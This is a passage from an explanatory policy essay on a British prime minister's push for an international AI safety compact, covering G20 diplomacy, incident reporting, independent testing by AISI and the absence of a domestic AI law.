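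Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China. If either refused, Burnham could gather a "coalition of the willing", a phrase from the Enikos article's headline. Its members could share tests and warnings and set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, but they could not restrain a developer in a country that stayed out.

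Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times. If the trend that AISI measured in cyber tasks continues, models will by then reliably complete tasks about five times as long as they could when he spoke. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. An early agreement on incident reporting, perhaps in the spring, would be more useful than a fuller text that leaders signed after the systems it described were out of date.

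### Asking abroad for what Britain lacks at home

The compact's second and third guardrails would commit countries to incident reporting and independent checks. British law requires neither from frontier developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a comprehensive AI law, and the government replied on 20 November, ten days before Burnham's statement. Business Quarter reports that the reply emphasised the role of existing regulators.

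When MPs asked Burnham about an AI bill, he said that common international principles should come first. That order is defensible. If many countries adopt the same duty together, no company can escape it by avoiding one of them, and the US government has less reason to single out Britain. Companies would also have only one set of requirements to meet.

Britain's case is weaker because other governments can ask why they should accept a duty that Britain has not. In 2009 Brown could tell his fellow leaders what Britain was doing about its own banks. Burnham can point to AISI, a better testing institute than almost any of theirs, but AISI still needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

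He could answer by publishing a draft British law that would take effect only once enough other countries had passed their own. Even a successful summit in Manchester would bring the question back to Parliament, because Britain would have no legal power to keep a promise that experts can check every frontier developer.
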